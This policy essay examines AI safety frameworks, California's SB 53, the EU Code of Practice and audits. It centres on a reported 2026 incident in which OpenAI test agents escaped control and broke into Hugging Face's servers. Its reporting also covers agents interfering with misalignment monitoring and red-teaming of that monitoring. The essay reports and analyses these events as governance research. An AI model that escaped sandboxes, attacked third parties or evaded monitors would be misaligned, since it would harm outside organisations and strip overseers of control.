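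OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had a system for monitoring agents but wasn't running it on the model that escaped because the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI had warned in its 2025 framework that a model able to get around sandboxes or monitoring could undermine the company's control of every other risk. The framework also required safeguards against misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developer didn't intend, when the company deployed a model with High cyber ability on a large scale internally. Whether a test with 1,200 agents counts as deployment is open to argument, and a rule built around releases is easy to overlook when no model is being released.

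### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that he called the attack "entirely foreseeable". The case rests on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. Both are broad areas of state law rather than rules about testing AI.

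Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Bonta wants court orders to end the alleged practices, repayment of money that OpenAI obtained improperly, any profits from the practices, and up to $2,500 from each of two defendants per violation. If the court counted 80 violations, the penalties would total at most 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000. The court could count many more, for instance by treating each misleading statement as a separate violation, but the orders would probably matter more to OpenAI than the penalties.

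In the complaint's most damaging allegation, Bonta says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had told the public about only 27 of these incidents. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September, set out a voluntary system for disclosing misaligned behaviour and included six reports.

These are one side's claims, and no court has ruled on them. OpenAI told Boone that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since July. Still, the suit suggests that a company can face legal consequences if it misleads the public about how well it follows a safety practice it adopted voluntarily.

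### Did launch pressure win?

The press reports are the best evidence that OpenAI put its launch schedule ahead of testing. Florida's attorney general also accuses the company of putting a fast release ahead of users' safety, according to Entrepreneur's *Florida Is Suing Sam Altman and OpenAI Over Public Safety Risks*. That allegation is also untested, and it mostly concerns harm to ChatGPT users.

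In August 2026, by contrast, OpenAI paused some work on its next model, Astra, and delayed the wider release to add safeguards, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026). It also stopped about two weeks of training to prepare the model for release, and put a larger training run on hold. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the journalist Alex Heath that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", in an interview quoted on the blog thezvi. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that, after further tests, it had rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. The further tests took more than three weeks, much longer than some testers reportedly had with o3.

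The pause shows that OpenAI doesn't always put the launch date first. But it acted just after an embarrassing break-in, when launching quickly carried unusual risks. The pause also covered only some of the work. The 2025 framework called for a halt to further development of a Critical model until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI hadn't yet settled on the Critical rating when it paused, so the partial pause isn't clearly a breach. The company had expected to update the framework before any model got that far, but it was still rewriting the framework in August, so the rules weren't ready when it needed them.

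Launch pressure also doesn't explain the July failure very well. According to Pachocki, OpenAI left the model unmonitored because it misjudged the model, not because it was in a hurry. Rushing may well make such misjudgments more common, but no public evidence links this one to a deadline.

Some OpenAI staff have defended the company's priorities. One, who posts as roon, wrote that it was a good sign for safety that OpenAI had taken down a "well loved system" for more testing even though this slowed its own research. The blog thezvi quoted him and replied that it was bad news that this counted as good news. One employee's post can't show what his colleagues think, but this is at least a case in which OpenAI accepted a setback to its internal work that customers would not see.

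### Did outside scrutiny spread the monitoring?

OpenAI was already monitoring some agents before anyone outside forced the issue. By March 2026 it had described a system that read the reasoning of its internal coding agents for signs of deception or other misaligned behaviour, according to ScatterAI's *OpenAI's Internal Coding Agents Are Already Being Monitored for Misalignment in Production* (2026). The system then grew as follows:

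| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| By March | OpenAI monitors internal coding agents |
| 7–13 July | Period of the Hugging Face incident that METR and Redwood mainly investigated |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the break-in; outside testers begin three weeks of work on its monitoring |
| 7 August | New monitoring covers Astra whenever it uses tools |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that the monitoring is compulsory for its most capable training runs |
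| September | California announces an investigation |
| 22 October | METR publishes the outside testers' findings |
| 29 October | OpenAI describes its wider coverage |

The outside testers, one from METR and one from Redwood, could read OpenAI's code and internal documents and interviewed about a dozen of its researchers and engineers. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reported gaps in the monitoring system's coverage as of 21 July. A week after its publication, OpenAI said in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) that it now monitors all evaluations of its strongest models and all their reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success.

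OpenAI made monitoring compulsory in August for reinforcement learning on Sol (an earlier model) and anything more capable. That was before publication, so publication can't have prompted the rule. California can't have prompted it either, unless its lawyers were in touch with the company before they announced their investigation. Rein and Kaufman also note that changes, which they didn't evaluate, were under way during their exercise.

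OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives the break-in and Astra's hacking ability as the company's reasons. Either might have been enough on its own. The new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing a job needs. A company whose agents have just attacked a third party has an obvious reason to accept the extra computing, whether or not anyone is investigating.

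Scrutiny may still have helped. The testers gave OpenAI's researchers and security staff a 61-page internal report well before the public version, and they could have pointed out problems in conversation even earlier. The August announcement emphasised training runs, while the October one also covered evaluations, the kind of work that had gone wrong in July. The prospect of METR publishing something may have encouraged the company to complete the expansion. However, outsiders would see much the same evidence if OpenAI had planned the whole expansion in July.

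It is also hard to call this a practice that staff built and then spread. OpenAI's researchers built the early monitoring system, but it isn't known whether they thought of it themselves or a manager asked for it. A company rule then extended it to the most capable training runs, so it is mandatory for the engineers in charge of those runs.

According to the newsletter Ninzaverse, someone at OpenAI built a bot that detects when a researcher accidentally trains a reasoning model in a way that breaks a company rule. The bot messages the researcher privately, then posts the case where all staff can see it. It reportedly revealed that OpenAI had broken the rule for months, on at least seven released models. A newsletter is weak evidence, but if the account is accurate, OpenAI did not enforce a rule it had set for itself until an employee automated the check.

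Wider coverage also doesn't guarantee that the monitoring works. Bonta's complaint notes that OpenAI reported in October that it had found internal agents that had been able to interfere with the monitoring. The company says it tests the system against past incidents and simulated attacks, and audits current activity, but outsiders have examined only the July version. METR or Redwood could check whether the coverage is as complete as OpenAI says by repeating their exercise on the current system. To find out whether their first visit made a difference, they would need to see OpenAI's plans from before 21 July. If those plans already included every reinforcement learning run and evaluation, the visit can at most have sped up the expansion.

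## Safety frameworks as a pledge and as a legal duty

Anthropic and OpenAI wrote safety frameworks before anyone required them to. Most other developers wrote theirs after promising governments in May 2024 that they would. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it. The companies that started early have more detailed frameworks on average, but two companies account for most of the gap. The legal duty is fairly easy to meet because a developer largely chooses what to promise. Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a separate document for the law. No public penalty for breaking a framework seems to exist yet in California or the EU.

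### The Seoul pledge

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The UK government, which hosted the summit with South Korea, announced that each company would publish a framework for measuring the risks of its most advanced models. The frameworks would state when severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" and how the company would keep risks below that level. If it couldn't, the company promised not to develop or deploy the model. The frameworks were due by the next summit, in France in February 2025, and there was no penalty for missing the deadline.

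*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that three of the 16 already had a framework: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. DeepMind published its first version only days before the summit and may have had the summit in mind.

Seven of the other 13 signatories later published a framework: Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of these documents, listed four signatories that still had none in December 2025: Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Zhipu AI and the Technology Innovation Institute. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI on its devices. Four more companies joined the pledge later, and two of them, Magic and NVIDIA, published frameworks.

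The pledge carried no penalty, yet just over half of the original signatories that lacked a framework went on to publish one. Some of the seven might have done so anyway, since frameworks were becoming normal in the industry. But Alibaba and DeepSeek, which didn't sign, hadn't published one, which is weak evidence that the pledge made a difference. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study which found that companies had also kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly, doing best on measures such as watermarking AI content and worst on protecting model weights.

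### Early and late adopters

Westphal, Gulati and Shortell (1997), in *Customization or Conformity?*, studied how more than 2,700 US hospitals adopted total quality management, a method of improving work by continually measuring it. Early adopters tended to fit the method to their own needs, while late adopters tended to copy the standard version, which made them look respectable but improved their efficiency less. If AI developers behave similarly, later safety frameworks should resemble the early ones in outline but have less substance.

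Two comparisons allow a rough test. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records which of nine elements, such as capability thresholds or conditions for halting development, appear in each of 12 companies' frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the same companies' frameworks from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, then takes a weighted average. Firm commitments score higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

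| Developer | First framework | Elements present, out of 9 | Content score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | 9 | 34% |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | 9 | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 9 | 20% |
| G42 | After the pledge | 9 | 24% |
| Meta | After the pledge | 9 | 21% |
| Microsoft | After the pledge | 9 | 18% |
| Amazon | After the pledge | 8 | 18% |
| xAI | After the pledge | 6 | 16% |
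| NVIDIA | After the pledge | 5 | 16% |
| Magic | After the pledge | 7 | 11% |
| Naver | After the pledge | 5 | 10% |
| Cohere | After the pledge | 4 | 8% |

The three early adopters score 29% on average, and the nine later ones score 16%. Microsoft's framework has every element in Anthropic's but scores only about half as high, as one would expect from the hospital study. Naver promises to test its models every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold. These numbers appear to be borrowed from the first version of Anthropic's policy, and Anthropic has since dropped them.

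Other details don't fit the hospital pattern. DeepMind adopted a framework early, at least on paper, but scores lower than G42 and Meta. Cohere and NVIDIA depart furthest from the standard outline, partly because they concentrate on risks in particular uses of their models. METR's March 2025 edition notes that Cohere's framework is mainly about risks to its business customers. Cohere adopted late and fitted the practice to its own needs, the reverse of what happened in hospitals, and it scores lower in both comparisons for doing so.

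The early companies have also had longer to improve their frameworks, and the scores are for revised versions. These companies build some of the most capable models, so they have more reason to write detailed rules. Money seems to explain less, since Amazon and Microsoft are rich and both score 18%. G42's score, the highest of the later group, needs particular caution because Stelling and colleagues worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit that helped to write G42's framework. They disclose this, and without G42 the later group's average would fall only to 15%.

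The hospital pattern therefore gets only a little support. The more robust finding is that no company did well. The median score was 18%, and a company that adopted the best existing provision on every criterion would have scored 54%. Stelling and colleagues found the widest gap in governance, where the best provisions would earn 75% but the median company earned 20%. This gap seems to reflect reluctance more than a lack of good ideas, since banks and airlines have had internal auditors for decades, yet seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero for internal audit.

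Companies outside the five leading developers had the top score on 16 of the 65 criteria. G42, for example, promises a yearly external audit. These companies may have good ideas, but a company whose models are far from any dangerous threshold can also promise a lot without expecting to have to do what it promised.

### Better outlines, weaker promises

Stelling and colleagues scored companies' written frameworks, not whether companies followed them. xAI committed in its framework to share evaluation results, but released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers normally report such results. Ratings based partly on conduct can differ substantially from ratings of the frameworks alone. AI Lab Watch, which covers a wider range of safety practices, gave Meta 5% and DeepMind 20%, although Stelling and colleagues scored their frameworks almost the same.

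xAI's framework also shows why counting elements can mislead. Between March and December 2025, METR's count for xAI rose from five elements to six. During that time, xAI replaced its February draft with a final version that dropped a commitment to external red-teaming of its safeguards and changed many instances of "would" to "may". The draft had said the company would immediately notify law enforcement in certain cases, and the final version said that it might. xAI also removed specific capability thresholds, a month after it released Grok 4, whose results on hacking tests exceeded them.

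DeepMind also weakened its framework. It had defined one threshold partly as AI research going twice as fast as in 2020–2024, but the new version refers only to "historical rates". It had also said it *would* update the arguments for a model's safety through red-teaming, and now says it *may* update them if monitoring after release makes this necessary. But the same revision added harmful manipulation to the risks the framework covers.

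Neither company clearly explained the weaker wording. Some of it may reflect what they had learned, as Anthropic said of its longer testing interval, but outsiders can't tell a sensible adaptation from a retreat unless companies publish their reasons, which a law can at least require.

### What California requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Stricter rules apply to "large" frontier developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The law mainly addresses catastrophic risk, meaning a material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

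| Duty | Who has to do it |
|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model | All frontier developers |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | All frontier developers |
| Make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers |
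| Publish a safety framework, carry it out and comply with it | Large developers |
| Review the framework every year, and publish any material change with reasons within 30 days | Large developers |
| Send the state assessments of catastrophic risk from models used internally | Large developers |

According to the National Law Review, the framework must cover how the company assesses catastrophic risk, uses outside evaluators, secures unreleased model weights and governs its internal use of its models. The law firm ZwillGen notes that large developers also must not mislead anyone about whether they comply with their framework. The law protects whistleblowers, and the attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation. Even for the smallest company that counts as large, one such fine is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue, so public embarrassment would probably do the company more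 harm.

SB 53 is an unusual mandate because it requires a company to keep promises it wrote itself. The law lists the topics a framework must cover but sets no minimum standard for most of them. Suppose one developer's framework promises at least 20 attempts at every task in its dangerous-ability tests, and another's promises "appropriate" elicitation. If both make only 10 attempts per task, the state could fine the first but would struggle to prove a violation by the second. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise the first company to copy the second's wording. That change would probably also make the testing worse, since people tend to follow vague instructions less closely.

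There is a good argument for starting this way. Early rules may entrench practices that don't work, but waiting leaves the public exposed, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. SB 53 lets companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own practices, and requires them to disclose evidence that officials can use to write better rules later. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes so fast. New York and Illinois have passed comparable laws.

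This approach depends on the state being able to check what it hears. Ontario's hospitals also reported near-perfect use of the surgical checklist.

### What the EU adds

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. They can show that they comply by signing a voluntary Code of Practice and giving the EU's AI Office a framework that meets the Code's terms. Developers that don't sign must still comply with the Act. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

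The Code is more specific than SB 53. A signatory must sort each systemic risk into measurable tiers, including at least one that its model hasn't reached, so that there is always a defined point at which the company should be more concerned. According to the Future of Life Institute's (2025) comparison of the Code with companies' existing frameworks, signatories must also base decisions to develop, release or use a model on whether its risks are acceptable, and assign responsibility for those risks at every level of the organisation. METR (2025) has published a free template based mainly on the Code, with example wording and blanks to fill in. This should help small companies, but it also makes it easier to produce a respectable framework without much thought.

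Measure 8.3 goes further and requires signatories to promote a "healthy risk culture", which comes close to requiring local ownership by law. In the Code's examples of such a culture, leaders explain the framework to staff, people can challenge decisions about risk, and the staff who assess risks have enough independence and the right incentives to do so honestly. Employees also use the reporting channels, and anonymous surveys show that they understand the framework and feel comfortable raising concerns.

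A regulator can order a company to remove some of the things that stop an engineer from acting on her concerns, though nobody can order her to care about a test. Most of the examples are of this kind, and they resemble what managers did at the two best Australian mines. The anonymous survey would be easy to spoil, though, because managers who need a good score to satisfy a regulator may press staff to give one.

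Eight of the 12 company frameworks scored 10% or less for practices that build a risk culture. NVIDIA, a late adopter, scored highest at 75%, for promising regular safety drills and interviews with engineering teams about early signs of risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its public summary for the EU, mentions security awareness, regular training and reports from employees, but not whether staff can safely challenge a decision. The fuller version that goes to the AI Office may cover this, but if so, only regulators can compare it with what happens inside the company.

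### One document for the law and another for the company

In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the new legal requirements. It kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as its "voluntary safety policy", to reflect what it considers best practice. OpenAI similarly published a separate Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026 and kept its Preparedness Framework.

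| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | OpenAI's own approach to the most serious risks | Baseline legal requirements in California and the EU |
| Risks | Biological and chemical, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
| Scale of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion from one incident |
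| Thresholds | High and Critical | Three tiers for most risks, some of them "exploratory" |
| What follows | High models need safeguards before release; Critical ones also during development | No release while the remaining risk is above an acceptable level |
| Changes | Safety Advisory Group reviews them and leadership decides | Legal staff oversee them, and OpenAI publishes reasons for material changes within 30 days |

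The thresholds overlap heavily. The second biological tier in the legal document covers models that can help novices create known threats, and its wording is almost the same as that of the High threshold in the Preparedness Framework. The third tier closely matches the Critical threshold. OpenAI's testers could therefore use the same biology tests for both documents.

In other respects, the legal document is broader but less specific. It covers manipulation, although OpenAI has set no tiers for it and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing. It also covers much smaller disasters. But it doesn't tie specific safeguards to specific tiers, and it has no equivalent of the rule that a Critical model needs safeguards during development. It covers OpenAI's released models, but it covers internal ones only "in some cases", when the danger is that they will get around human oversight.

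The legal document has the stricter procedure for changes. Material updates go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, and OpenAI must reassess the whole document at least once a year. If it finds that it has broken the EU Code, it must draft a plan to correct this. Those rules would have been useful when xAI and DeepMind made changes without explanation.

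Anthropic follows the same general pattern, with a compliance framework and a separate voluntary policy. The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control, and uses tiers of AI capability to assess these risks. Anthropic says much of the framework evolved from practices it had followed for years. The voluntary policy can go beyond the law "or otherwise" differ from it, so the company is free to strengthen or weaken the policy.

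### Decoupling or a legal floor

A sceptic would call this decoupling, with one document for show and another to guide the work. OpenAI's legal staff oversee changes to one document, while its safety advisers and leaders control the other. The more definite promises about which safeguards a dangerous model needs and when are in the document that OpenAI doesn't designate as its framework under California law.

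In its December announcement, Anthropic praised SB 53 for ensuring that transparency commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later" as models improve or competition grows. Two months later, the company dropped its voluntary policy's implied commitment to pause development. SB 53 wouldn't have prevented the change even if Anthropic had made that policy its legal framework. The law would have required only that the company publish its reasons, which it did anyway, at length.

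The more charitable reading is that the legal document sets minimum requirements, while the voluntary one lets a company set goals it isn't sure it can meet. Companies would set fewer ambitious goals if missing any of them could lead to fines. Legal penalties could also add to the pressure on judgment that Karnofsky described at Anthropic.

For OpenAI, the floor reading fits the text somewhat better, because the two documents share thresholds and refer to each other. But a floor protects people only if it is high enough, and this one consists mostly of judgments about what is "acceptable" or "appropriate". Decoupling also depends on what people do, which can't be determined from the documents. Having two documents hardly matters if the same engineers run the same tests for both, but the sceptic is probably right if one team tests models while another writes reports for regulators. Regulators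 could find out by asking testers which document they use to decide whether a result is serious enough to delay a release.

### The first complaint under SB 53

About six weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking it. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the dispute concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI had rated High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework this rating required safeguards against misaligned behaviour, such as deception or sabotage, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

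OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, meaning it could work independently for extended periods. It acknowledged that its wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the point in the safety report released with the model. OpenAI had no definitive way to measure this autonomy, so it relied on indirect tests and its experts' opinion to judge that the model lacked it. Critics answered that the wording was clear, and that if it wasn't, OpenAI should have changed it before the release.

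The critics are right about the timing, because a company that explains an ambiguous rule on the day it has to apply it will tend to choose the convenient meaning. Anthropic had a similar problem when it narrowed its security standard the month the standard took effect. It is much less certain that OpenAI broke the law, because nobody has established what counts as a violation of a company's own framework. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

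Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little: "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. A similar complaint would be harder to bring now because OpenAI has since named the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under SB 53, and that document doesn't contain the disputed requirement. No public evidence suggests that OpenAI split its documents to make such complaints harder, and Anthropic had already split its own. California could still argue that a company misled the public about its voluntary policy.

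### An attack that the law didn't cover

SB 53 largely failed a harder test in July 2026, when AI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state found the incident fell short of the law's reporting threshold. The threshold mostly concerns death, injury and catastrophic risk, and the agents hadn't physically hurt anyone. OpenAI itself disclosed the attack.

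A month later, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. It also wanted the law to make developers monitor these models for attempts to bypass another organisation's security and reach its confidential information. OpenAI had opposed an earlier California bill and supported SB 53 only after Newsom signed it.

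The request may have been partly public relations, since it came after an embarrassing month. But a common rule would also stop rivals from saving money by skipping the monitoring that OpenAI had just begun to pay for. A Google DeepMind employee gave the same reason for wanting government intervention, asking whether anyone thought xAI "would ever slow down voluntarily".

California sued OpenAI in November. The first page of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites older laws, not SB 53. The complaint accuses OpenAI of failing to follow "its own internal policies" and of misleading the public about its safeguards. SB 53 could still matter in the case, because California's unfair competition law lets the state rely on breaches of other laws. But the state could have brought this case, its most serious action against an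 AI developer so far, without a law about safety frameworks.

Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This maximum fine is far larger than California's. No fine over a safety framework appears to have become public in the first four months, but that is too short a time to conclude much.

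California may soon go further. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) reports that the attorney general and a state senator have proposed "speed limits" on AI development.

### New York's hiring audits

New York City shows what can happen when a law leaves companies to decide whether it applies to them. Since July 2023, the city has enforced Local Law 144, which requires employers that use automated tools to make or substantially assist hiring decisions to obtain an independent audit for bias and publish a summary. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) searched the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 published audits. The other 373 employers had not necessarily broken the law, because some didn't use such tools and others could decide that their tools didn't influence decisions enough to count. An outsider therefore couldn't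 tell a violation from an exemption. Enforcement was also weak. The city had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, but when the state comptroller's auditors re-examined the same companies in a 2025 review, they found at least 17 possible cases. AI regulators have an easier job in one respect, because so few companies train models large enough for SB 53 to cover that officials could examine every one of them.

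### Proposals for outside audits

The most common proposal for making frameworks more credible is to have outsiders check them. In 2024, Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. SB 53 requires a company to describe how it uses outside evaluators but does not require an audit. Singer and colleagues argue that California needs a stronger system for evaluating and assessing models, and better information on serious incidents. Some of Singer's co-authors have since joined Anthropic or the state office that receives incident reports, so they know the subject well but are not all independent of it.

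The EU Code already requires signatories to have qualified outsiders evaluate their models, unless a model is similar to one already known to be safe or the company has looked for evaluators and can't find any. OpenAI's legal framework says only that the company "may" obtain outside input. Among the voluntary commitments, G42 promises a yearly audit of whether it complies with its framework, while Anthropic's yearly review covers only procedures.

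An audit of procedures can establish that a company ran a test, but a weak test run on schedule would pass. To find out whether people did the work well, an auditor would need to repeat some of it. Suppose a developer ran 50 evaluations of a new model and did ten of them badly, with too few attempts or the wrong tools. If an auditor picks five at random and repeats them properly, the chance of including at least one of the bad ones is:

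1 − (40/50 × 39/49 × 38/48 × 37/47 × 36/46) ≈ 69%

Ten repeats would raise the chance to about 92%. The auditor has to choose the sample, and only after the company has finished. Otherwise, the company could take special care over the evaluations it knows the auditor will check. Repeating a sample would take much less work than repeating every evaluation, but it would reveal only poor execution. If all 50 evaluations tested the wrong things, the auditor would need the freedom to design new ones.

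Auditors also need independence. Stelling and colleagues warn that a company could promise an audit and then choose auditors who lack expertise or depend on its goodwill. None of the 12 frameworks they scored includes a promise to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. Anthropic's redactions to METR's work show why such a promise matters, though some secrecy is reasonable. A regulator could receive the full report and publish a shorter one, so the audited company wouldn't decide what the public learns.

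An auditor who comes once a year will still miss most of what happens on ordinary days. The British observers who found surgical teams skipping checks did so by watching them in the operating theatre. The closest equivalent for AI would be to place a few outside experts with the testing teams for weeks at a time, as OpenAI did with the two researchers who examined its monitoring, and to do so before something goes wrong.
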